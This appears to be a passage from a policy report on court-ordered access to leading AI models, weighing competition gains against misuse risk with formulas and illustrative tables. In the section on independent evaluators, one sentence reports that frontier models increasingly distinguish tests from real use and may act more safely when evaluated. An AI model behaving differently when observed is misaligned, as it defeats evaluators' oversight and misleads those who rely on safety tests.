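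The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models on a simulated network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, which was all 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

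That is a large gain in capability, but it isn't yet an estimate of marginal risk. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result applies to an order to hand over the weights but not to an order to serve one more customer on the usual terms. The assessor would also need a result for the best open-weight model on the same network, with the same time and computing budget.

There is much less evidence about how much models help people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on exercises from a national security competition. The study was about teaching, and results from one student can't show how much a model would help people in general.

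*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) has a more useful design. Contestants worked with an AI assistant during a live 24-hour hacking competition, while the researchers ran AI agents on the same new challenges without human help. If an agent can finish an attack by itself, a novice who starts it has about the same chance of success as the agent, so an assessor can learn most of what a trial with people would show by testing the model alone. The user's skill still matters when the agent keeps getting stuck.

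### Biological misuse

The best evidence from a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared 77 novices who could use language models with 76 who relied on the internet. The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three virology tasks. Four people in the language model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

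The result leaves open whether the models helped. Only nine people finished the sequence in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

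Language models may have helped with cell culture, one of the individual tasks. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with language models succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without them. That difference was statistically significant, but it fell just short of significance when the researchers counted everyone. The people who dropped out may have differed between the groups, and a study that tests several tasks has several chances to find a difference by luck, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result either way.

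The comparison group also makes the trial less useful to an assessor. The trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones on most measures. Anyone can therefore probably now download a model that is at least as capable in general, which makes the help that the trial tried to measure part of the baseline. A trial for a mandate would compare a group using the closed model against a group using the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

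Computer-based studies are cheaper and cover more kinds of work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, typically one each, so each task had few participants. The models themselves are now very strong on questions like these, and AISI found that they outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. But the laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that novices can turn a model's good advice into a working experiment.

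Biology also has defences that don't depend on the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues count this screening as part of a society's resilience. An assessor who looks only at the information the model can provide will miss these obstacles.

### Why risk can jump at a threshold

Risk need not rise evenly with a model's lead. Many attacks consist of a long series of steps, and the attacker fails if any one of them fails. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent and allow no second try, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" has 32 steps:

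| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95% scores only slightly better on a test of single steps, but it is more than five times as likely to finish the attack. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry. Still, the pattern is similar in Zero Energy, where one model failed every time and its successors always succeeded.

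Capabilities can jump between versions of the same product. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An order that covers a named service could therefore become more dangerous when the firm updates the model behind it.

For a mandate, the position of the threshold can matter more than the size of the lead. Crest scores 75 on the general index, 15 points ahead of the open-weight frontier. Opening it up would take attackers past the threshold if a hazard becomes serious at 70, but may add very little if the hazard becomes serious at 80. A model only two points ahead of the frontier could be worse than Crest if those two points span the threshold.

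Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that biological risk probably wouldn't arrive so abruptly. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, and governments would react to the first few deaths.

That argument is reasonable for the most common attackers and the familiar poisons, which don't spread from person to person. It is weaker for a contagious agent, because the first successful attack could itself be the disaster. It also depends on governments being able to act on the warning. They can order a developer to cut off hosted access within hours, but they can't recall weights that people have already copied.

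### When access helps defenders

The skills that help an attacker find a flaw can also help the software's owner find it. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the government's cyber coordination centre is testing frontier models in its own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

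An assessor should subtract these gains from the added harm. If an order gives access to a security company that the developer had refused, and the company's customers repair their systems sooner as a result, the order could reduce risk overall. If the company has no defensive use for the model, there are no such gains to subtract.

Defenders benefit from a repair only once they install it, though, and an attacker needs only one system whose owner hasn't. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

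The order in which people get access can change the result. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights last. A court could similarly require that defenders get access before other customers, and the delay would harm a maker of legal software much less than a permanent refusal.

Biology is less favourable to defenders. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. He presented this as a worry that testing should settle. If he is right, the credit for helping defenders should be much smaller in biology than in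 cybersecurity.

### Many small additions

The method has a weakness when authorities make many decisions. Suppose an authority approves any order that raises expected harm by no more than 2% from its level after the previous order. After 20 such orders, expected harm could be almost 49% higher than before the first order.

The authority could limit the total risk added by its orders. It would do better to measure that total against a forecast of what attackers could have done without any mandates, revised as new open-weight models appear, than to measure every order from the same starting date. A fixed starting point goes out of date because open-weight models would have improved without any orders. After two years, the authority would be blaming its mandates for risks that would have existed anyway.

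Simple addition can also overstate the total. If orders give ten rivals monitored access to the same model, an attacker mainly gains more companies to try to sign up with or break into. This raises the chance that at least one of them is careless, but it doesn't make the attacker ten times as capable.

### An order that raises its own baseline

A mandated transfer of weights can make the next transfer seem to add little risk. Suppose a court orders Crest's developer to give the weights to a rival, and somebody steals the rival's copy and publishes it. Anyone can now carry out 55 of the 100 test attacks. A second developer's model, Summit, can carry out 60. Giving others access to Summit would now add only 5 attacks to the baseline, when it would have added 40 before Crest's weights were published.

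The small figure is the right one for the decision about Summit, because refusing access to it would not take Crest away from anybody. The mistake, if there was one, came earlier. An assessor who looks at the Crest order should count what a leak would do over time:

harm from a leak = extra harm per month × months until open-weight models would have caught up anyway

If open-weight models would have reached 55 attacks in six months anyway, the leak adds six months of exposure. It adds more if open-weight developers use Crest to build better models of their own, because later models then arrive early too.

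This reply reduces the problem but does not remove it. A series of leaks, each a few months ahead of the last, could keep dangerous capabilities permanently ahead of the defences. The authority should therefore assess a programme of weight transfers as a whole. Hosted access raises the baseline much less, although rivals could still distil the model from its outputs.

### A baseline that both sides can argue

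Nobody knows exactly what attackers can already do. The NCSC's annual review in early November came with the caveat that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements concern somewhat different things, but a lawyer could cite either as evidence of what attackers can already do.

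Illegal resellers make the baseline harder to set. If criminals can already buy stolen access to closed models, a rival could argue that those models belong in the baseline and that an order adds no risk. An assessor could accept this where the supply is cheap and reliable. But a reseller's access may end as soon as the developer closes the account, whereas an order might last for years. Counting all illegal access would also make an order look safer when the developer's controls are worse.

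Each side also has an incentive to contradict itself about open-weight models. The developer will want to say that they are far behind Crest when it argues that access is dangerous, but that they are close when it denies being dominant. The rival must argue that no open-weight model can replace Crest for its business but that one can for an attacker. In June, when Anthropic wanted to restore sales of Fable 5, it argued that weaker models could reproduce what had alarmed officials.

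Both positions can be consistent. A model may be far ahead of its rivals in law but only level with them in hacking, and a business may need speed and reliability that an attacker can do without. But the assessor should require each side to use the same test results for both of its arguments and explain any difference. If the results support a range of estimates, the assessor can work out the harm at both ends. If an order is acceptable only at the optimistic end, that is a reason to choose a safer form of access, such as a monitored service instead of the model's weights.

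Some uncertainty will remain whatever the tests show. Kapoor and colleagues say their method covers known risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The developer's evidence and its motives

The dominant developer usually knows the most about what its model can do. It can test the model without safeguards and study its users' attempts at misuse. But it benefits if the assessor concludes that sharing the model is too dangerous.

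The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, notes that the company can observe only its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Even an honest developer's records are therefore poor evidence about the baseline, though they are good evidence about whether its safeguards work.

Officials and commentators have questioned whether the warnings are sincere. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, cast doubt on AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit development. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a danger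 of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US developers are raising the alarm while cheap Chinese models cut into their business.

The dispute sharpened in July, when Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed after some delay. Anthropic didn't, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout.

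Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning US businesses from using them would shield US developers from competition but do nothing about criminals. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chips, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

Techdirt (2026) considered this self-serving. It argued that if testing catches dangerous models regardless of how developers made them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. It also warned that compulsory testing could become paperwork that only large companies can afford.

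The point about distillation is fair for misuse by criminals. But Amodei's main stated worry was that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI for military superiority and repression. Testing before public release wouldn't stop a government from using a model it never releases. The cost of testing is a more serious concern for a mandate, because a small rival might not be able to afford it. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, which helps start-ups that train small models but not a rival that wants access to Crest.

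Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive. Critics said those warnings had helped bring about the June restrictions on Anthropic's own models. A company that invents dangers to protect its sales would not want that result, though it might have failed to foresee it.

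The other side has interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, Z.AI publishes such models and co-wrote the framework for managing their risks, and a rival that asks for access wants the model. These interests are a reason to check each party's claims, but an assessor who dismissed every interested party would have few sources left.

### What independent evaluators can check

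Independent testers can check a developer's claims about capability quite well. They can run the closed model and the best open-weight model on the same tests, with the safeguards removed from both, and report the difference. They can also try to break the safeguards on the version a rival would receive. AISI's work on the Zero Energy network shows that a public body can do much of this. Its published results on that network cover only OpenAI's models so far, but it expects to test other developers' models.

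Outsiders can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, but they need the developer's help to test a closed model without them. A court or authority could make that help a condition of the security defence. A developer that said Crest was too dangerous to share would then have to let an evaluator test it under confidentiality. If the developer refused, the assessor could give its warnings less weight.

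Testing has limits even with full access. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave more safely for an evaluator than for a customer. Evaluators also can't observe how many people would attempt an attack. To estimate that number, the assessor needs information from police and intelligence agencies, incident reports from victims, and records from several developers.

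Despite the argument over motives, there is some agreement about independent testing. Amodei wants it before release, and Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for the most capable open models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security if they regularly publish the weights of capable models that have passed an independent risk evaluation. That plan would leave the choice to developers, but a mandate could use the same condition. The evaluator's finding, rather than the developer's or the rival's, would then determine whether the weights could be shared.

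## Step 5: Estimate the gain to competition at the same lead

The assessor now needs to estimate how much the order would improve competition, for the same model and the same form of access, and compare that gain with the added harm. A mandate helps some companies more the further ahead the model is, but only up to a point.

### Application makers and rival developers

A mandate could help either of two groups, but in different ways. *Application makers* build products on a model that somebody else trained, as Windsurf did. *Rival developers* train their own models.

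An application maker gets most of what it needs from hosted access. It wants the best available model, on the same terms the developer's own product gets, and some assurance that the supply will continue. Having the weights would also make it independent of the developer and let it keep its customers' documents on its own servers. Gail Slater, then the US Justice Department's antitrust chief, said that being able to build on open models removes a significant barrier to entry for start-ups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). But running a large model is expensive, so for many small firms hosted access is worth nearly as much as the weights.

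For a rival developer, weights are worth far more than hosted access. Hosted access lets it compare its own model with the leader's, write code faster and, unless someone stops it, collect outputs for distillation. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI for using Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. With Crest's weights, a rival developer could sell Crest without paying to train it and build its next model from those weights.

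The largest developers' terms of service already restrict such uses. Google prohibits customers from using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI prohibits using its models' output for that purpose. Anthropic's terms forbid building any "competing product or service" without its approval, and Brookings points out that this could also cover a coding or legal app. A mandate could override the ban on competing apps but leave the ban on competing models in place, which would protect application makers without giving rival developers a research tool.

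### Why the gain may be largest at the frontier

Application makers that want a leading closed model have few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that three companies received 88% of business spending on hosted models in 2025 and that Meta received another 8%. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite Menlo's finding that the top three had 86% of the coding market. These shares are a year old, and the technical lead has changed hands since. A May 2026 Brookings commentary reports that nine in ten companies in a 2025 class at the start-up incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on the same three developers.

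The developers are also moving into their customers' businesses. If models become similar and less profitable, developers will need revenue from applications to pay for their data centres. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms won't build their own critical software. Still, a developer with the best model and a competing application has the means and a reason to hold back its customers.

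Some economists and investors answer that no leader can exploit its position for long, because a better model is always a few months away. Ramzanali and Rajan reply with the idea of a serial monopoly. They argue that small advantages compound quickly when technology moves fast, so a developer can turn a brief lead in models into a lasting one in applications.

Suppose a coding start-up loses 5% of its customers in each month that it lacks the best model, and none of them return. It loses about 19% of its customers during a four-month lead. After three such leads, it has lost 46% of its original customers.

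The calculation depends on customers staying away and on the start-up being refused access each time. Both conditions are doubtful. Business customers change models, as OpenAI's loss of market share since 2023 shows, and the next leader may be willing to sell to the start-up. The argument is stronger for a small company that runs out of money during the first four months and closes before the next model arrives.

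If short leads matter, lawsuits will usually come too late. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in a September 2026 speech, published in part by the European Commission, that traditional enforcement can lag behind digital markets and that rules set in advance are needed. Baer and Wheeler make the same argument about technology markets in general in *Too little, too late*. So an assessor should credit a mandate with gains to competition at a four-month lead only if the duty is already in force when the lead begins.

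### Why the gain may be smaller

A refusal to supply ruins a customer only if the customer has no other supplier. Brookings observes that when coding models improved sharply around the start of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that could do the new work. A start-up that lost access to one could use another. Under the formula in Step 2, a mandate would be worth no more than before if Crest's lead over open-weight models doubled from 15 points to 30 while another developer stayed one point behind Crest.

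All three developers could refuse the same start-up, since they all sell coding tools and are expanding into other business applications. But a developer that refuses gives up revenue that a competitor could take. Unless they agree to refuse together, which antitrust law prohibits, a developer that doesn't compete directly with the start-up has good reason to serve it.

Open-weight models also limit what the developers can charge. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that a company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that the best closed models can do and open-weight models can't. They expect that set of tasks to stay small because matching a leading model later costs much less than building it first. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, a better model released less than two years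 later. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made training so cheap, but a company that copies the method doesn't have to repeat that research.

Prices offer mixed support. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and, by August 2025, only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. But Anthropic currently charges $8 for Fable 5.2. The comparison is imperfect because these are different companies' products, and a model with a higher price per token can cost less for a job if it needs fewer tokens. Still, the 2025 fall doesn't prove that the best model keeps getting cheaper. Open-weight models put the most pressure on models they can match, such as Par.

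A neutrality rule would do little to lower a high price for Crest, because the developer could charge every customer the same high price. It would have to charge its own coding tool division that price too, but the money would stay within the company. A transfer of weights would bring prices down, since two companies would then sell the same model.

The evidence on how many start-ups could switch to open-weight models is mixed. Brookings' May commentary reports that nearly all the start-ups in one Y Combinator class depend on three closed developers. Its March commentary quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who estimates an 80% chance that a start-up seeking his firm's support uses a Chinese open-source model. Both could be true, because many start-ups use several models. An assessor needs to know how many would fail if they lost access to the closed models, which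 neither figure shows. The assessor could ask start-ups to run their products on the best open-weight model for a week and report how many tasks fail.

### Power that doesn't come from the model

A developer may owe its strength to an advantage, such as distribution, that access to its model would not give a competitor. Google has put its Gemini models into its search engine, and Meta its AI into WhatsApp and Instagram. In the Google search case, the monopoly also rested partly on distribution. A start-up with guaranteed access to Gemini would still have to persuade people to install its app.

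Computing capacity is another source of power. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a model developer it partnered with priority over a start-up for scarce chips. An order to hand over Crest's weights would be of little use to a start-up that can't get chips to run them.

The role of customer data is less certain. In theory, more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that this matters much now. Much of developers' recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on customers' conversations. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again for work that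 is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, doubts that large technology companies can extend their power into AI. He finds that AI developers usually work with several large platforms, and he lists former leaders, including Nokia and BlackBerry, that new products quickly displaced. He sees little basis for antitrust intervention so far. His examples show that leaders can lose their position, but they don't show that the companies those leaders shut out in the meantime survived.

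If a firm's market power comes from distribution or chips, the gain to competition from opening up its model may be unrelated to the model's lead. The better remedy would target the source of that power, such as a ban on exclusive distribution contracts.

Even where the model matters, the gain to any one application maker has a ceiling. A coding start-up may lose most of its customers once its model is 15 points behind the best, so it can't lose many more by falling 30 points behind. A program for drafting routine contracts may reach the point where a better model makes no visible difference. The total gain across application makers can still grow with the lead, because each improvement makes AI useful in new trades, but an assessor shouldn't simply double the gain at 15 points to get the gain at 30.

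### The investment objection

The most common economic argument against compelled sharing is that it weakens the incentive to build the best model. Suppose Crest costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns $250 million a month, after running costs, until a rival has a model as good. If the lead lasts nine months, the developer earns $2.25 billion and makes a profit of $750 million. Now suppose a court makes it give the weights to a rival after three months, and competition between the two removes the margin. The developer then earns only $750 million and makes a loss of $750 million, so it would not have built Crest if it had expected the order.

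Hosted access at the normal price has a much smaller effect, because the start-up pays for what it uses. The developer mainly loses what its own coding tool would have earned from the start-up's customers. If that is $10 million a month, the profit on Crest falls from $750 million to $660 million, and the project is still worthwhile.

A right to demand weights would also reduce rivals' incentive to invest. A rival that can obtain Crest through a court can save $1.5 billion. If several rivals do this, the market ends up with more sellers but fewer companies able to train a leading model.

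Goldstein and Salib support the objection with a theory from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. In this theory, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may already be near this optimum, with about four companies at the frontier and many followers that compete away their profits within months, so they would leave it alone for now. They mainly argue against utility-style regulation, in which the government lets one firm dominate and controls its prices and quality. They think this would be disastrous in a field where even experts can't predict which approach will succeed.

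### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics to examine how rules that reward openness affect two companies. A *generalist* has already trained a general-purpose model, which a *specialist* can adapt to a particular field. The regulator sets an openness standard and a penalty for falling short. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how far to improve it.

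Revenue equals the final performance of the model. Each further improvement costs the specialist more than the last, but openness makes improvement cheaper. A more open model also saves the generalist hosting costs, at the price of lost revenue and a release cost equal to openness times starting performance. For a given division of revenue, the specialist's best choice is

improvement = *w*(1 − *d*(1 − *w*) − *cw*) / 2

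where *w* is openness, *d* is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, and *c* is the running cost per unit of performance.

The formula doesn't include starting performance, so if *w* and *d* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, the specialist adds about 0.19 whether the model starts at 0.1 or at 1. This gain almost triples the weak model's performance but raises the strong model's by only 19%. The generalist's release cost is 0.05 for the weak model and 0.5 for the strong one.

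This explains the main result, that a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off when the starting model is weak, but can at most shift gains from the generalist to the specialist when the model is strong. A badly chosen rule can do worse. If the penalty is too small for the standard, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose and the model is no more open than before. If the standard and penalty are both too high, the generalist withdraws the model from the market.

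This is some evidence that the total gain from opening a model, as a mandate would require, doesn't automatically rise with the model's capability. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that an improvement of a given size costs the same, and earns the same, at any starting level. A specialist might be able to do much more with a strong model than with a weak one. The game also has no rival developers, so it represents capability but not a lead over anybody. The generalist pays for its initial training before the game begins, so the result can't show whether compelled openness would have deterred that investment.

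### Replies to the investment objection

Goldstein and Salib's own figures weaken the objection somewhat. They argue that AI is not a natural monopoly because training costs little compared with the size of the market it opens up. GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. If so, a developer could give up some market power and still have good reason to train the next model. But the leading developers also spent heavily on research and were losing money overall, which limits the force of this reply.

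Application makers also invest, and a founder who expects the model supplier to copy a successful product or cut off its access has less reason to build one. Ramzanali and Rajan see innovation in applications as the main benefit of neutrality. A mandate might therefore reduce investment in models slightly and increase investment in the products that use them, and the theory of innovation alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

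A court can also design an order to protect much of the incentive. It could set a royalty, or delay a transfer of weights until the developer has had time to recover its costs. But a long delay would reduce the gain to competition, because Crest's lead might be gone by the time the rival received the weights. A duty to provide hosted access at the usual price largely avoids this conflict.

### How competition itself affects safety

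Competition can change how careful developers are, so the gain and the risk are not entirely separate. In September Ribera argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. One sound reason to think so is that a hospital with several suppliers can leave one whose model leaks patients' records. Another is that if businesses rely on several independently built models, a hidden flaw in one won't affect everybody.

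Competition for customers disciplines AI suppliers best when the customer suffers the harm. A law firm has little reason to leave a supplier whose model could also help a stranger attack a power company. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable without doing much to limit proliferation.

Other members of the European Commission have stressed the opposite danger. The day before Ribera's speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring leading US developers together to discuss risks (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, said companies must keep control of their systems despite relentless competitive pressure to relax their efforts (Cyprus News Agency, *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν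 αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ*, 2026). A developer with a two-week lead may lose it by spending nine weeks on safeguards.

*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) considers private standard setting as one response, since industries from construction to electronics already have bodies that set safety standards in advance. AI companies want to go further and agree to slow development, which is why they have sought the antitrust exemption mentioned in Step 4. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. A debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is about whether they need an exemption or existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety.

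A mandate's effect on this race depends on whom it helps. Equal terms for application makers would increase competition among coding tools and legal software, but would bring rival developers hardly any closer to the leader. Giving a rival developer the weights would erase the leader's margin and leave it less time to test its next model.

But developers also have less reason to race if the winner has to share the prize. This is the investment objection again, except that someone worried about the speed of development would count the lost investment as a benefit. An opponent of mandates who argues that sharing will both discourage investment and speed up the race needs to explain how both can be true. They can be if developers spend less overall but rush each model to market to earn what they can before an order takes effect.

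Too little competition is also dangerous. In June, Ribera warned that economic, technological and informational power was collecting in the same few hands (MLex 2026). If one company had a model far beyond anyone else's, its managers alone would decide who could use it and for what. A rogue employee, or a government that took control of the company, would have a capability nobody else could counter. Ramzanali and Rajan add that if models become better than people at improving models, the leader might never lose its position.

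The benefit of spreading capability would grow with the lead, probably faster than any gain to application makers. But hosted access provides little of this benefit, because the developer keeps the weights, sets the limits on use and has sole access to its unreleased models. A court could create a second centre of control only by having the weights given to another organisation, which would give thieves another target. An assessor who counts reduced concentration as a benefit should credit it mainly to orders that transfer weights, and should ask whether the recipient can protect them as well as the developer does.

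## Step 6: Weigh risk against gain, with worked numbers

The assessor now has estimates of the model's lead, the access an order would add, the harm that could follow and the gain to competition. The calculations below express the harm and the gain in dollars so that they can be compared. The dollar amounts and probabilities are illustrative unless the text names a source, because nobody has measured most of these quantities for a real mandate.

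### The formula and its break-even point

Let *w* be the number of months before open-weight models catch up, *V* the gain to competition in each of those months, *p* the added chance per month of a serious incident, and *H* the cost of that incident. Then

net value = *w*(*V* − *pH*)

Suppose *V* is $200 million and *H* is $50 billion. For scale, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so the incident would cost as much as five weeks of all the cybercrime on Earth. The order breaks even when *pH* equals *V*, which happens at

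*p* = *V*/*H* = $200 million / $50 billion = 0.4% a month

That is one serious incident about every 21 years. If the order adds less risk than that, it does more good than harm.

A longer lead makes the order's net gain or loss larger but doesn't change the break-even point, because *w* multiplies both the gain and the harm. If *p* is 0.2%, the order is worth $100 million a month, or $400 million over a four-month lead and $1.2 billion over a year. If *p* is 0.6%, the order loses the same amounts.

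### When the added risk jumps

A lead can also be measured in points, and a larger lead can change *V* and *p* themselves. There are reasons to expect the gain to level off (Step 5) and the risk to jump once a model can complete a whole attack (Step 4).

Anterola and colleagues collected results that fit such a jump. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Even so, no model released before 2026 had finished the attack.

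Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 and a hazard becomes serious at 70. An order granting access to a model that scores below 70 adds a 0.1% monthly chance of an incident, and one for a model above 70 adds 1%. The gain to competition is $20 million a month for each point of the model's lead over the best open-weight model, up to $200 million a month.

| Model's score (illustrative) | Lead in points | *V*, $ million a month | *pH*, $ million a month | Net value, $ million a month |
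|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 69 | 9 | 180 | 50 | +130 |
| 71 | 11 | 200 | 500 | −300 |
| 75 (Crest) | 15 | 200 | 500 | −300 |

A larger lead strengthens the case for the order up to the threshold, but with two more points the risk outweighs the gain. If the threshold were at 80, the order would be worth $150 million a month even for Crest.

An assessor who doesn't know whether Crest is above or below the threshold should average the two risks, weighted by their probabilities, rather than use only the likelier one. With these figures, the order breaks even when the chance that Crest is above the threshold is one in three. An assessor who thinks Crest is probably safe, with a 60% chance of being below the threshold, should still reject this order, because the 40% chance of being above it exceeds one in three.

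### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four kinds of order and shows the restricted model both with and without vetting. *H* is $50 billion throughout.

| Order (all amounts illustrative) | Months of lead | *V*, $ million a month | *pH*, $ million a month | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model level with open weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted access to a generally sold model | 4 | 200 | 5 | +780 |
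| Hosted access to a restricted model, with vetting | 6.5 | 50 | 15 | +228 |
| Hosted access to a restricted model, no vetting | 6.5 | 50 | 500 | −2,925 |
| Immediate transfer of weights | 4 for the gain, 6.5 for the risk | 200 | 250 | −825 |

**Par is level with open-weight models**, so it has no lead and the formula gives zero for both gain and harm. An attacker has little reason to want it. When AISI compared models of similar hacking ability, a long attack run cost about $85 on the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2. The order's remaining benefit is reliable service for customers who can't run a large model themselves. If that is worth $5 million a month and compliance costs $1 million, the order is mildly worthwhile. Even a transfer of Par's weights might be acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of open weights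 may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

**A generally sold model four months ahead.** An order to serve one more customer on the usual terms adds very little access, so *p* is only 0.01%, mostly to allow for a careless reseller. The order has a net gain of $780 million, and the risk would have to be 40 times larger for the security objection to hold. These figures assume that no other company sells an equally good model during the four months. If a competitor catches up after one month, the gain stops then, but the small added risk continues until open-weight models catch up, and the net gain falls to $180 million.

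For **a restricted model with a strong cyber lead**, the gain is smaller because only security companies need what the public version blocks. This lowers the break-even risk to 0.1% a month, so whether the gain outweighs the risk depends almost entirely on the vetting.

Anterola and colleagues offer a rough check on the two risk figures. In their model, selling Mythos Preview to the public adds $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Most of that comes from phishing and other common crimes, which open-weight models can already help with. About $18 billion a year, or $1.5 billion a month, comes from the ability to finish a long attack. They assume that vetted access leaves 0.9% of the public exposure for gangs that attack large companies. Applied to the $1.5 billion, that gives $13.5 million a month, close to the $15 million in the table.

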